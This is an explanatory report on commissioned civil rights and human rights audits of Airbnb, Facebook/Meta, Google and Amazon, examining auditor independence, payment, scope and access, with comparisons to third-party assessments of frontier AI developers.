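# Commissioned Rights Audits of Tech Companies and Their Lessons for Third-Party AI Lab Assessments

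## What are commissioned rights audits and third-party AI lab assessments?

In a commissioned rights audit, a company asks and pays an outsider to review how it affects people's rights. Among technology companies, the practice dates from 2016, when guests of the home-rental platform Airbnb reported that hosts had turned them away because of their race. Airbnb asked Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, to lead a review. In 2018, Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, also brought in Murphy, and Google and Amazon later commissioned their own audits. Over the same years, Meta also paid consultancies to study its effects in countries such as Sri Lanka and the Philippines.

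Companies that build the most capable AI systems now let some outsiders test their models before release. These assessments are newer and more technical than the rights audits, but in both cases outsiders need the company's permission to see anything that isn't public. The oldest rights audit is ten years old, which is enough time to see what a company did with the results.

### Civil rights audits and racial equity audits

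*Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) defined civil rights as the rights of individuals to be free from unfair treatment or discrimination in areas such as education, employment, housing, credit and voting. US state and federal laws protect characteristics including race, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability, national origin, religion and age. A civil rights audit examines whether a company's policies, practices and products discriminate on such grounds, intentionally or not. The definition in *Making the Case for Business Civil Rights Audits*, a statement by the US rights coalition The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, is based on discriminatory effect.

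A racial equity audit is the same exercise as a civil rights audit, but centred on race. The terms are used loosely. PolicyLink, a US institute for racial and economic equity, uses "civil rights audit" for both kinds in its *Civil Rights Audit Standards* (2024). Ronald Machen, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, distinguishes between the two in an interview for KPMG's *What to know about civil rights audits*. Some of the groups that pressed for audits after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 specifically wanted racial equity audits.

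Civil rights auditors assess a company against the principles behind US anti-discrimination law. Murphy (2016), in *Airbnb's Work to Fight Discrimination and Build Inclusion*, named the two most prominent federal laws for lodging and real estate as Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fair Housing Act of 1968. Under PolicyLink's standards, the auditor asks whether the company is preventing discrimination in line with the principles behind such laws and advancing equal opportunity. The auditor does not rule on whether the company broke the law. An auditor who comes across a possible violation reports it to the company, and any legal investigation happens separately.

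This leaves room to ask for more than the law does, as Airbnb's new nondiscrimination policy did in 2016. It also means that two competent auditors could measure the same company quite differently. In June 2022 GeekWire reported that the field had no widely accepted metrics and that companies chose which parts of their business to have reviewed. Axios' *"Racial audit" playbook pushed on companies with lacking practices* (2021) described ten standards that Murphy had proposed to limit that freedom. PolicyLink drew on that work for its own nine standards.

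### Human rights impact assessments and due diligence

Human rights reviews start from international standards, mainly the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The Guiding Principles cover, at a minimum, the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights and the fundamental labour principles of the International Labour Organization. This scope is much wider than discrimination, since it includes free expression, privacy and assembly for everyone. The Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law.

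Under Principle 17, companies should carry out continuing human rights due diligence. The company assesses its actual and potential effects on people's rights, acts on what it finds, tracks whether its response is working, and tells outsiders how it is dealing with the harm. How much effort a harm deserves depends on its severity, which is based on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and how hard it is to undo.

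One method of assessment is the human rights impact assessment (HRIA), which the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Introduction to human rights impact assessment* defines as a process for identifying, understanding, assessing and addressing a business's adverse effects on human rights. The institute doubts that desk research alone can produce a thorough HRIA, because assessors need to do fieldwork and hear from the people affected. The institute's *Information on HRIA for businesses* treats a specific project, activity or country as the natural subject of an HRIA.

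Companies can also choose a quicker review. After the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, Meta commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, to review its conduct there. Meta (2025) explained in its final update that it scoped the work as "rapid" due diligence instead of a full HRIA so that the project could start sooner.

The United Nations Guiding Principles do not require a company to hire an outside assessor. Under Principle 18, a company can draw on internal expertise, independent external expertise or both. Principle 21 calls for the company to publish enough information for others to judge its response, but not the assessment itself. A company that pays for an outside human rights impact assessment (HRIA) and publishes it therefore does more than the Principles call for.

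The choice of standard affects what a reviewer finds. Murphy and Cacace used a civil rights standard. They criticised Facebook for placing free expression above equality and non-discrimination, and objected that it had left up posts by President Trump about voting. BSR used a human rights standard and concluded that Meta's actions in May 2021 appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, partly because the company had wrongly removed their posts. The events were different, but Murphy and Cacace treated free expression mainly as a competing value, while BSR treated it as a right that the company appeared to have infringed.

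### What "independent" can mean

Reviews of a company can be internal, contracted or fully external, depending on the reviewer's relationship to the company. In an internal review, the company's own staff do the work. In a contracted review, outsiders do it under an agreement with the company, usually for a fee. Every commissioned audit is of this type. A fully external review involves no agreement with the company, as when researchers and journalists reproduced the booking refusals on Airbnb.

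People apply the word "independent" to all three. In *AI auditing*, a survey of how organisations audit AI systems, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) count an assessment as independent if the people doing it are separate from the team that engineered the system, even when both work for the same employer. They call auditors "internal" if they have a contract and "external" if they don't. By these definitions, the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to use are internal, as was Murphy at Facebook.

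PolicyLink looks instead at the auditor's conduct and history. The lead auditor certifies in writing that the team exercised its own judgment, had no conflict of interest and had never defended the company against allegations of discrimination. A fee from the company does not disqualify an auditor. Elizabeth Umphress, a professor of management at the University of Washington, told GeekWire, however, that paid reviewers have a conflict of interest and might judge their client more favourably.

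The same audit can therefore fit all of these descriptions. Relman Colfax (2020), the law firm that worked on the Facebook audit, described it as conducted independently. Birhane and colleagues would class it as internal, and Umphress would scrutinize the fee. All three use the word correctly, but they are variously asking whether the auditor is independent of the engineers, the payroll or the money.

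Control over the report should be considered separately from who leads the audit. Murphy, a civil rights leader from outside Airbnb, led the company's audit, and the report carries Murphy's name. But the review ran through a standing group with members from 18 Airbnb departments, and its summary credits that group with producing the report. The audit was therefore less detached from the company than Murphy's leadership alone would suggest.

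A contract can give auditors access to a company's staff and records. External auditors struggle to get the information they need, as Birhane and colleagues point out, and companies can retaliate against them. BSR, under contract, interviewed Meta's staff and analysed internal data on how the company had enforced its rules in Arabic and Hebrew. Whether the benefits of such access outweighed the harm from the auditors' ties to their clients depends on the case.

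### Advice and opinions

Rights auditors mostly give advice, so the word "audit" is a little misleading. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that neither of them wrote, then signs an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture. BSR described the primary purpose of its Israel and Palestine review as giving Meta "prioritized, action-oriented, and decision-useful recommendations", and made 21 of them. Some of its findings were serious, but BSR had no pass-or-fail standard and drew no conclusion about whether Meta had complied with the law. It also warned that the internal data it had seen fell short of the quality needed for detailed, formal disclosure.

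PolicyLink likens civil rights audits to financial audits. In both, auditors should be independent, the work should happen in the normal course of business, and the report should cover the company's risks comprehensively. These similarities are procedural. Civil rights audits lack a fixed external rulebook, and Machen acknowledges in the KPMG interview that "audit" has no defined meaning in this field. Machen adds that a law firm can carry out a civil rights audit under legal privilege, which protects the results from opponents in a lawsuit. That protection would make little sense for a financial auditor's opinion, which is written for investors to rely on.

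A review's recommendations are not binding. The company decides which to accept, and it can publish a review without endorsing it. Meta, for example, attached a note to its 2025 update saying that publication did not mean it agreed with any of BSR's findings. The obvious measures of an advisory review are therefore how many recommendations the company carried out and whether the changes lasted. A company can score well on both if the recommendations were easy, so neither shows whether the advice was good.

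### Assessments of frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "near" as no more than a year behind the best systems on a broad set of capability tests. A third-party assessment is an evaluation of such a company's models, safeguards or practices by an outside organisation. For example, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test unreleased models for safety problems and report their findings to the developers. Developers have fixed some of those problems before release.

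Assessors may also check a particular claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for something closer to a financial audit, in which a qualified party systematically examines a company to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. Their proposal covers misuse of AI systems, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. Most current assessments are narrower and rely on public information. When developers do give assessors access, they can influence the timing, the scope and what is published.

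### The cases and the points of comparison

The main rights audits, roughly in order of their start, were these:

| Company | Review | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Civil rights audit, led by Laura Murphy | Announced June 2016; report September 2016 |
| Facebook | Civil rights audit, by Murphy and Relman Colfax | Began May 2018; updates December 2018 and mid-2019; final report July 2020 |
| Meta | HRIA for Sri Lanka, by Article One Advisors | Commissioned 2018 |
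| Meta | HRIA for Indonesia, by Article One Advisors | Commissioned 2018 |
| Meta | HRIA for the Philippines, by Article One Advisors | Commissioned 2020 |
| Meta | HRIA for India | Summary published July 2022 |
| Meta | Rapid due diligence on Israel and Palestine, by BSR | Commissioned September 2021; published September 2022 |
| Google | Civil rights audit | Commissioned by June 2022 |
| Amazon | Civil rights audit of policies for hourly employees, led by former US Attorney General Loretta Lynch | Announced April 2022 |

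GeekWire also listed Uber among the companies that had commissioned audits by June 2022, and reported that Microsoft planned an audit of its workplace policies. Airbnb's audit took about three months and Facebook's took two years. The Israel and Palestine review took a year from commission to publication (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine*, 2022).

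These reviews can be compared with one another and with assessments of AI developers on several points, including who commissions the review, who sets its scope, and what access the reviewer gets. The company always formally commissioned the review, though civil rights groups and members of Congress had called for the Facebook audit. That audit covered only the United States and the core Facebook app, not Instagram or WhatsApp. Facebook gave Murphy and Cacace a full-time support team of three and part of the time of more than 15 other employees.

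Audits can differ in what the company publishes and who checks the follow-up. When Murphy started at Facebook, the company had not committed to publishing anything, and it did so only after pressure from advocates. Airbnb issued follow-up reports in 2019 and again six years after its audit, and Meta wrote its own updates on BSR's recommendations.

The table covers only nine reviews, and six of them concern Meta, so a pattern across them may reflect Meta more than audits in general. All nine were voluntary, so the sample leaves out firms that refused a review. Most of what is known about results comes from the companies themselves. For instance, Meta's public summaries of its country assessments list the kinds of steps it took after the Sri Lanka and Indonesia studies, but don't match them to the 28 and 37 recommendations those studies made.

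## Who asked for the rights audits, and how independent were the auditors?

Guests, campaigners, lawmakers and shareholders pressed the companies for audits and often got them, but the companies chose and paid the auditors.

### Complaints, lawmakers and shareholders

At Airbnb, the pressure came from guests and researchers. Penn reports in *Meet The Black Woman and Civil Rights Activist Behind Airbnb's Battle* that a Harvard team found some Black people had more difficulty renting rooms through the site, and that one person who accused a host of discrimination filed a federal lawsuit. Other guests told their stories online under the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack. Fortune (2016) reported that some said a host had turned them down, claiming the home was taken, then accepted them when they reapplied with a different name and a white person's photo. Airbnb approached Murphy in late May 2016 and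 announced the review on June 2. Margulies writes in *Building a Framework that Supports Civil Rights in Corporate America* that the first contact came from an acquaintance of Murphy's with connections to the company.

Facebook's critics were better organised. A coalition of civil rights and digital rights groups pushed for an audit because they saw it as less adversarial than other ways of changing the company. They complained about white nationalists publishing Black activists' private details, foreign actors interfering in elections, and advertisers discriminating, as communication researchers Baik and Sridharan (2022) recount in *Big Tech Civil Rights Audits Should Be Mandated By Law*. Murphy spent the first six months interviewing more than 100 civil rights organisations about their concerns, which informed the audit's topics.

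At Amazon, the pressure came from investors. Shareholders in the United States can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting. KPMG counted about 19 proposals for civil rights or racial equity audits in 2021 and more than twice as many in 2022, according to Fortune (2023). Amazon announced its audit in an April 2022 filing, almost a year after shareholders began asking for one (CBS News, *Amazon is planning a racial equity audit of its workforce*). In the same filing, its board urged shareholders to vote against a separate proposal for a diversity and equity audit (CNN Business, *Amazon to conduct racial equity audit led by former US attorney general*).

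Google also faced a shareholder proposal, but the timing suggests that investor pressure wasn't the only reason for its audit. Google's parent company, Alphabet, hired the law firm WilmerHale in September 2021, according to WilmerHale's *Report On Google Civil Rights Audit* (2023). Democratic senators led by Cory Booker had called for an audit that year. Shareholders voted in 2022, when the audit was already under way.

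Alphabet's board opposed the proposal anyway. In Alphabet's *2022 Proxy Statement* (2022), the board told shareholders that an audit would not give them "substantial additional information". It said the company had hired Debo Adegbile, the WilmerHale partner who was leading the audit, "to inform our work and program development", but it did not mention the audit.

The proposal won 22.39% of the vote, according to PRI's *Racial Equity Audit at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Alphabet's founders hold outsized voting power. Without insiders' votes, support was about 64.3%, according to Open MIC's *Majority of Alphabet Independent Shareholders Vote To Support A Racial Equity Audit*. In June 2022 the campaign group Color Of Change still described Google as silent on the subject in its *Racial Equity Audit* (2022). The company had started the audit that shareholders and campaigners were requesting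 nine months before.

The review of Israel and Palestine resulted from a recommendation by the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta created to review its decisions about posts. In September 2021 the board asked the company to have an independent body examine whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias. The board asked for a reviewer with no ties to either side of the conflict but did not ask for independence from Meta, so a consultancy paid by Meta could meet the condition.

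### The auditors' other ties

Every company had a financial tie to its auditor through the fee. The other ties varied more, and several began only after the audit.

Airbnb brought in its own paid help and advisers to work with Murphy. Fortune (2016) reported in July of that year that the company had enlisted Eric Holder, a former US attorney general. Margaret Richardson, who had been Holder's chief of staff in government and worked at the same law firm, advised the Airbnb team from outside. Richardson wasn't the auditor, but joined Airbnb's policy staff in August, a month before Murphy published the report.

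Murphy's relationship with Airbnb continued for years. Reuters' *Airbnb Is Revamping Its Rules to Help Fight Racial Discrimination* (2016) described Murphy, the report's author, as a consultant hired by the company. When Airbnb reviewed its progress in 2019, Savali's *Airbnb Works To Clean Up Its Reputation For Racial Discrimination* called her a "current Airbnb senior advisor." Murphy wrote the foreword to that review, Airbnb's *Three Year Review* (2019), and said in it that she had worked closely with the company since 2016.

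In the foreword, Murphy praised Airbnb for "industry-leading work to fight bias", while acknowledging that hosts still discriminated against guests. She listed as an achievement the company's Open Doors programme, which helps guests find another place to stay after they report discrimination. Later in the document, Airbnb disclosed that guests had accepted only 512 of the 6,045 offers of help it made between October 2016 and March 2019. Color Of Change, which had also worked with Airbnb, objected in a statement that the review ignored the company's contribution to gentrification. By 2019 Murphy was assessing the results of her own advice, so the foreword is best read as an adviser's view, though an adviser may well know more about a company's progress than a stranger does.

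The leaders of Facebook's audit, Murphy and Cacace, also stayed on. They disclosed in their final report that they had both agreed to keep consulting for the company and were still discussing what the work would cover. Cacace's law firm, Relman Colfax, was already helping Facebook develop civil rights training for its staff. Airbnb, which Murphy had also audited, later hired Cacace to direct its anti-discrimination policy and said in the announcement that Murphy "continues to advise" the company.

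The jobs came after the audits, and Airbnb and Facebook had a good reason to want people who already understood their problems, so not all of this is evidence of bias. But an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to go easy on the client. A list of jobs can't rule out that possibility, so it has to be checked against what the auditors wrote.

WilmerHale represented the cloud software companies Stackdriver and Orbitera when Google bought them in 2014 and 2016, The Washington Post reported. That work was less compromising than it sounds, because the firm acted for the sellers. Its work for Twitter was arguably more relevant. When the audit came out in March 2023, WilmerHale was representing Twitter before the Supreme Court in a case about whether social networks, including YouTube, could be liable for terrorist content. Google, which owns YouTube, had a stake in the outcome. Neither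 tie would break PolicyLink's rule against auditors who have defended the company against claims of discrimination.

The auditors' working relationship with the companies may have mattered more than either. WilmerHale worked closely with Google's in-house lawyers, and Google changed some of its practices in response to conversations with the audit team. At Facebook, the auditors helped write the questions that staff would use to spot civil rights problems in new products. Both teams were therefore partly reviewing changes they had helped make, which is useful for improving a company but a weakness if outsiders want a detached verdict.

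Amazon gave its audit to Loretta Lynch, by then a partner at the law firm Paul, Weiss. Lynch leads the firm's practice in civil rights and racial equity audits, so the rising demand shown in Fortune's figures is a growing market for her services. The prospect of more work could make an auditor either more lenient or more rigorous. A harsh report might scare off the next client, but a report that nobody believes is of little use to a company whose shareholders have demanded one.

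Meta chose and paid BSR to conduct the Israel and Palestine review. BSR also runs a membership network for companies, so if Meta was a member, the two had a second financial tie besides the fee. That tie would be worth disclosing in the report, but it would add little to the basic problem that BSR was assessing its own client.

### What Facebook's auditors wrote about Facebook

Facebook's final audit report, published in July 2020, shows that paid auditors can criticise their clients. The auditors credited the company with real progress. For example, Facebook had agreed to stop advertisers from targeting US housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or zip code, and had written strong rules against interference in the 2020 census. But the auditors also described several of the company's decisions as serious setbacks for civil rights, including two made by its top leadership.

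The first was about fact-checking. In September 2019 Nick Clegg, Facebook's vice president of global affairs and communications, said the company had been exempting politicians from its third-party fact-checking programme and would continue to. Facebook would also treat politicians' speech as newsworthy and leave it alone unless the risk of harm outweighed its value to the public. A month later Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, defended this approach in a speech at Georgetown University.

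Murphy and Cacace accepted that free expression mattered, but thought it should apply equally. They argued that the exemption let powerful politicians ignore rules that bound everyone else, which created "a hierarchy of speech". They also found Facebook inconsistent, because it had been willing to limit misinformation about COVID-19 and rein in anti-vaccination campaigners but was far more reluctant to act on false claims about voting.

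The second decision concerned three posts that President Trump made in May 2020. The auditors thought that two of them, about mail-in ballots, facilitated voter suppression, and that the third spread hateful or violent speech. Facebook left all three up and said they didn't violate its rules. The auditors told the company at the time that the posts clearly did.

Facebook had spent two years strengthening its rules on voter suppression with the help of the auditors, Murphy and Cacace. They objected to the posts and also feared that Facebook had now severely weakened those rules by reading them so narrowly. Other politicians could copy the posts and, with the fact-checking exemption, mislead people about how to vote months before a presidential election. The auditors thought the senior executives who made the decisions had not sought or applied enough civil rights expertise, and they called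 the results "devastating".

Facebook responded on June 5, when Zuckerberg promised to reconsider its rules on voter suppression and incitement to violence, and to build a hub with reliable voting information. On June 26 the company announced labels for posts about voting, new guidance on enforcing its voter interference rules, and more openness about when it treated a post as newsworthy. It also widened its ban on inflammatory ads to cover claims that people of a particular ethnicity, immigration status or similar characteristic threaten others' safety, health or survival. The auditors had wanted the ban to also cover claims that a group threatens a country's culture or values.

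Murphy and Cacace considered most of these changes improvements, depending on how Facebook enforced them, though the voting labels had a more mixed reception. But when they published their report on July 8, Facebook had still not reversed its decisions about the Trump posts, and they still considered the fact-checking exemption a harmful step backward.

The June changes can't be credited entirely to the audit either. The auditors described them as a reaction to an uproar among civil rights leaders, elected officials, and current and former staff. Some civil rights groups were organising an advertising boycott, and some were threatening to stop meeting with the company. Facebook would probably have had to act even without an audit.

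### Does payment soften a report?

The Facebook report shows that a paid auditor can criticise its client even when it has a financial reason to hold back. The auditors were discussing further paid work with Facebook when they published the report.

One report can't refute the weaker claim that payment makes criticism less likely, and the other audits offer some support for it. The Washington Post noted that the Google audit was more muted than Facebook's and emphasised existing initiatives and "opportunities for improvement". The audit did make some substantive recommendations, such as a ban on YouTube videos that intentionally misgender people. By Amazon's account, Paul, Weiss suggested no structural changes to the company's policies or programmes. One of the firm's findings was that Amazon could do more to promote its employee affinity groups to hourly workers, according to HR Brew's *As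 some companies publicly back away from DE&I, Amazon quietly stands firm* (2024).

But the companies paid all of these auditors, so payment alone can't explain why one report was scathing and the others mild. The choice of auditor might explain it. Facebook hired a career civil rights advocate and a civil rights law firm, while Google and Amazon hired large corporate firms. The contrast isn't clean, because WilmerHale's Adegbile also had a civil rights background, including senior roles at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund. The auditors' contact with outside groups also differed. Murphy heard from more than 100 civil rights organisations at Facebook, while WilmerHale interviewed more than 200 Google employees but got feedback from just over a dozen civil rights organisations and other outsiders.

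The mild reports may also have been accurate. Amazon's audit covered only its hourly workforce in the United States, which raises different questions from a platform that carries political speech. Readers can't conclude that an auditor was timid just because the report was mild, or right just because it was harsh.

Murphy's two audits are perhaps the most useful comparison, because the auditor was the same. Both companies paid her and gave her continuing work, yet she was enthusiastic about Airbnb and deeply critical of Facebook. She told Penn that she had a reputation to protect and didn't need the work, so she first made sure that Airbnb was serious. An auditor in that position can risk displeasing a client, which someone building a business might find harder. But by Murphy's account, Airbnb's leadership was also more cooperative, so we can't tell from the comparison how much her verdicts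 reflected her willingness to criticise a client and how much they reflected the client's behaviour.

Experts who took no part in the Airbnb audit could be blunter. Benjamin Edelman, a researcher who had studied discrimination on the platform, called its 2016 report a step in the right direction but said it did little to address how to fix the problem. Fortune reported that he considered many of the proposed measures to be of "uncertain or unproven effectiveness".

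### Judgement and position

Auditors have independence of judgement when they are free to reach and state conclusions the client dislikes. They have independence of position when they are protected from the client's power to end, narrow or ignore their work. At Facebook, Murphy and Cacace had considerable independence of judgement but very little independence of position. They could write that the Trump posts broke Facebook's rules, but they could not make Facebook remove the posts.

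The auditors saw this problem and tried to solve it inside the company. Murphy and Cacace wanted the vice president for civil rights, whom Facebook had agreed to hire, to be "in the room" when executives made difficult decisions about posts. They also wanted civil rights reviewers to be able to pause or stop a new product until the company had dealt with the risks. They argued that these reviewers should sit outside the product teams, because people whose job is to launch products have less reason to hold one back. Facebook instead agreed to add civil rights questions to some of its product reviews, and all but one of those reviews were voluntary.

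An auditor's weak position can also impair her judgement, because she can only judge what she has seen. In 2019, while the audit was running, Facebook's researchers found that hate speech on the platform disproportionately targeted minorities. Baik and Sridharan, citing the Washington Post, report that the company did not share this research with its civil rights auditors. Murphy and Cacace were free to write whatever they liked about hate speech on Facebook, but they lacked some of the most relevant evidence.

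Facebook could also run other projects that undercut the audit. In 2018 it began a separate audit of alleged bias against conservatives, which the civil rights advocates saw as an attempt to balance one political side against the other. Later that year the public learned that Facebook had been paying a public relations firm to do opposition research on civil rights groups, including Color Of Change, while it was paying Murphy to gather those groups' concerns.

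The auditors had so little formal power that they depended on outsiders. At Facebook, senior management became more involved only after advocates applied pressure. Murphy had promised in 2016 to "personally hold them to their word" at Airbnb, but an auditor whose client ignored the advice could only complain privately, publish what the company allowed, or resign.

### What civil rights groups gained

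The groups that pushed for the audits knew about these limits and took part anyway. In *Civil rights audits as counterpublic strategy*, Baik and Sridharan (2024) examined why by interviewing people involved in the Airbnb and Facebook audits and analysing texts about the audits. According to their earlier essay, the interviewees included Murphy and members of Color Of Change, the Brennan Center for Justice and MediaJustice. The study can show what participants thought they gained from the audits, but not whether discrimination fell.

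Baik and Sridharan found that the groups worked with and against the companies at the same time. The groups used the audits to press for compliance with civil rights law and for action on harms that existing law didn't cover. They hoped for some immediate "harm reduction" for users, while citing the audits' shortcomings as evidence that the government should regulate the platforms.

The drawbacks were that the companies shifted some of the responsibility for fixing their platforms onto others, and the groups had to deal with attempts to co-opt civil rights or turn them into a partisan issue. Advocates who negotiated with Facebook told the researchers that the company made a show of listening to defuse criticism but largely avoided substantive change.

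Interviewees felt more positive about Airbnb than about Facebook. Baik and Sridharan attribute the difference to the scope and scale of the two audits and to how committed the companies' leaders were. Airbnb's problem was narrower and fell within a well-established area of civil rights law. Facebook's problems ranged from election disinformation to advertising and biased algorithms, and its auditors had limited resources and limited access to its data. The explanation is plausible, but two cases can't show which difference mattered most. The researchers also favour legally mandated audits, and their interviewees had a stake in how the audits turned out.

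They concluded in 2024 that the audits may be most valuable for their limitations and failures, which campaigners can use to argue over who is responsible for harm on the platforms. Facebook's audit gave campaigners unusually good material, because they could quote the auditors the company had hired when arguing that it could not be trusted to police itself.

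## Who decided what the auditors could examine?

The companies mostly decided what the auditors could examine. Google, Amazon and Meta each set the subject of their own reviews. At Facebook, civil rights groups influenced the choice of topics, but the audit covered only one of the company's apps in one country, and the auditors didn't explain who set that limit. The auditors' access to staff, documents and data also varied between reviews.

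| Review | Covered | Left out | What the auditors reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018–2020 | The main Facebook app in the United States, across nine topics | Instagram, WhatsApp and other countries | Assigned support staff and senior executives; incomplete details of AI fairness projects |
| Google, 2021–2023 | Workforce, selected products, and economic and charitable programmes, mainly in the United States | Some products and most activities abroad | More than 200 employees; internal policies, reports and guidance |
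| Amazon, 2022–2024 | Policies and programmes for US hourly employees | Corporate staff, products, sellers, communities near warehouses, Whole Foods and PillPack | Listening sessions, a survey of thousands, hundreds of documents, interviews with managers |
| Meta on Israel and Palestine, 2021–2022 | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in May 2021 | Meta's wider role in the region | Staff, internal enforcement data, individual cases and affected people |

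### Facebook: many topics, little time

The civil rights groups that Murphy interviewed asked for seven topics: voting, Facebook's internal accountability for civil rights, the moderation of posts, advertising, workforce diversity, fairness in algorithms, and privacy. Murphy and Cacace covered all seven and added the 2020 census and COVID-19 during the audit. They acknowledged treating the topics with "varying degrees of depth because of time limitations".

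Urgent work on the census, the election and the pandemic left the auditors too little time for a comprehensive analysis of privacy, so they made no detailed recommendations and mostly passed on Facebook's descriptions of its own practices. For example, Facebook told them it had tested its facial recognition on different skin tones since 2018 and had adjusted the algorithms as a result, but the auditors didn't give the test results. Adding the census was still probably the right choice, because rules against census interference had to be ready for 2020 and a study of privacy could wait.

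The auditors had good access to the people who wrote Facebook's rules. Besides their support staff, they worked with a task force of senior executives that met every month. In 2020 some task force members also met weekly with specialists to work through the auditors' proposals on voter suppression.

Murphy and Cacace had worse access to technical work. Facebook told them about Fairness Flow, a tool that looks for gaps in the data used to train an algorithm and checks whether its predictions are equally accurate for different groups. It also described a trial in which product teams could consult colleagues with more expertise in fairness. They couldn't judge whether any of this worked, partly because the projects were new and partly because they lacked "full access to the full details". They still recommended making such checks mandatory across the company. That was reasonable advice about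 procedure, but they couldn't tell readers whether Facebook's algorithms were biased.

Murphy and Cacace had a contract with Facebook, but they still needed outside research, which provided some of the most relevant evidence on advertising. After Facebook restricted the targeting of housing, job and credit ads in 2019, researchers at Northeastern University and the non-profit Upturn suggested that one of its algorithms for choosing an audience could still produce biased results. Murphy and Cacace cited this research and criticised Facebook for moving too slowly on the problem.

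### Google: a broad audit of policies

Google asked WilmerHale for a wide audit covering its products, workplace, economic programmes, suppliers and philanthropy. The work ran from September 2021 to March 2023. WilmerHale concentrated on YouTube and advertising, which it thought had more potential to affect users' civil rights, and looked at some practices in Search and the Google Play app store. It did not evaluate every product, although Google's *Human Rights* describes the work as an audit of the company's "policies, practices, and products".

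The audit centred on the United States, with a limited review of diversity programmes in other regions and of how Google moderated posts in other languages. Even so, WilmerHale found that Google wrote its guidance on misleading ads in English and sometimes simply translated it for reviewers elsewhere. The firm recommended involving fluent speakers from the start in markets where election misinformation was a particular concern.

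WilmerHale relied mainly on interviews and internal documents. For AI, it reviewed Google's published principles, the teams that apply them, staff training and the procedures for assessing risk, but it described no tests of the AI systems. It could therefore report that Google had a principle against unfair bias and a process for applying it, but not how often biased products got through that process. The firm may have seen more than it disclosed, because it left confidential and legally privileged material out of the report.

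WilmerHale's list of subjects did not include Google's contracts with immigration enforcement agencies, which Color Of Change (2022) had raised during the audit. The firm's work for other clients suggests how much an audit's scope depends on the client's brief. According to WilmerHale's *Civil Rights Audits, DEI Assessments, and Culture Reviews and Investigations*, its audit of Goldman Sachs assessed "certain externally facing initiatives", while an audit of a fast-food company covered its workforce, franchisees and suppliers. Some variation is natural between such different businesses, but a reader can't tell what the firm examined just from knowing that it carried out a civil rights audit.

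### Amazon: one part of the workforce

Amazon's shareholders had asked for a much broader audit than they got. Their 2022 proposal, reprinted in the company's proxy statement (Amazon, 2022), requested an audit of Amazon's effects on civil rights, diversity, equity and inclusion, with input from civil rights organisations and communities if the board wished. It mentioned surveillance, Amazon's products and environmental harm in communities of colour, as well as lawsuits over hiring and promotion. A similar proposal had won 44% of the vote the year before.

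The board replied that Amazon had already committed to a racial equity audit and that "a separate audit of the same issues is unnecessary". The issues differed, because Amazon's audit covered only US hourly employees and excluded staff at Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, and PillPack, its online pharmacy. The board had a better answer on surveillance, because New York University's Policing Project had completed a civil rights and civil liberties audit of Ring, Amazon's home security business, in 2021.

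Color Of Change's *Tell Amazon to conduct a full racial equity audit now!* calls the narrow audit a "smokescreen" because the audit left out Black corporate employees, Black-owned businesses that compete with Amazon, and Black communities affected by Amazon's warehouses and its dealings with the police. The petition's language is polemical, but it is right about the gap, because an audit of hourly employees can't show whether Amazon harms the people who live next to its warehouses.

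Even the number of employees the audit covered is a little unclear. Amazon's proxy statement mentioned nearly one million US hourly employees, while HR Brew reported in 2024 that the audit had examined policies for more than 750,000. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, since Amazon elsewhere described the audit as covering hourly employees in Operations, which includes its warehouses.

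Within that group, Paul, Weiss heard from many more people than WilmerHale did at Google. Amazon reported that the firm held in-person listening sessions around the country, surveyed thousands of hourly employees, reviewed hundreds of documents, and interviewed site leaders, senior executives and human resources staff. In its summary, Amazon did not give the survey's response rate or say whether the firm had analysed pay, promotion and discipline records.

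Those records matter because interviews alone can't establish whether a policy affects racial groups differently. HR Brew reported that Paul, Weiss recommended monitoring data on complaints and performance management to make sure outcomes were fair across groups. That was sensible advice, but it doesn't show whether the auditors had compared those outcomes themselves. If they hadn't, they missed one of the most direct ways to answer the question Amazon had set them.

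### Meta: a rapid review of one month

The Oversight Board had asked for a "thorough examination" of possible bias, covering automated moderation and posts from inside and outside the region. Meta kept to rapid due diligence instead of a full HRIA, explaining in its response to the review that it had begun planning before the board made its recommendation (Meta, 2022).

BSR started work in September 2021, four months after the violence, and finished in April 2022. Meta and BSR gave no estimate of how long a full HRIA would have taken, so the time saved is unknown. Another five months passed before publication, so some of the benefit of a faster review was lost.

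BSR had the best access to evidence about individual decisions. It used staff interviews and internal enforcement data, and reviewed cases in which Meta had removed posts or restricted accounts. It also interviewed affected people in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere, though it did not report how many.

With that access, BSR could trace a mistake to its source. During the crisis, Meta hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results, although people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. BSR learned that an outsourced worker at Meta had added the hashtag to a block list while copying terms from a US Treasury list that named the Al Aqsa Brigade. Outsiders who saw that the hashtag had disappeared would have struggled to find out why.

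Because BSR examined all three apps, it also found that WhatsApp had unintentionally disabled the accounts of some journalists and academics, and that technical faults had reduced the reach of Instagram stories. An audit limited to the main Facebook app, like the one in the United States, would have missed both problems.

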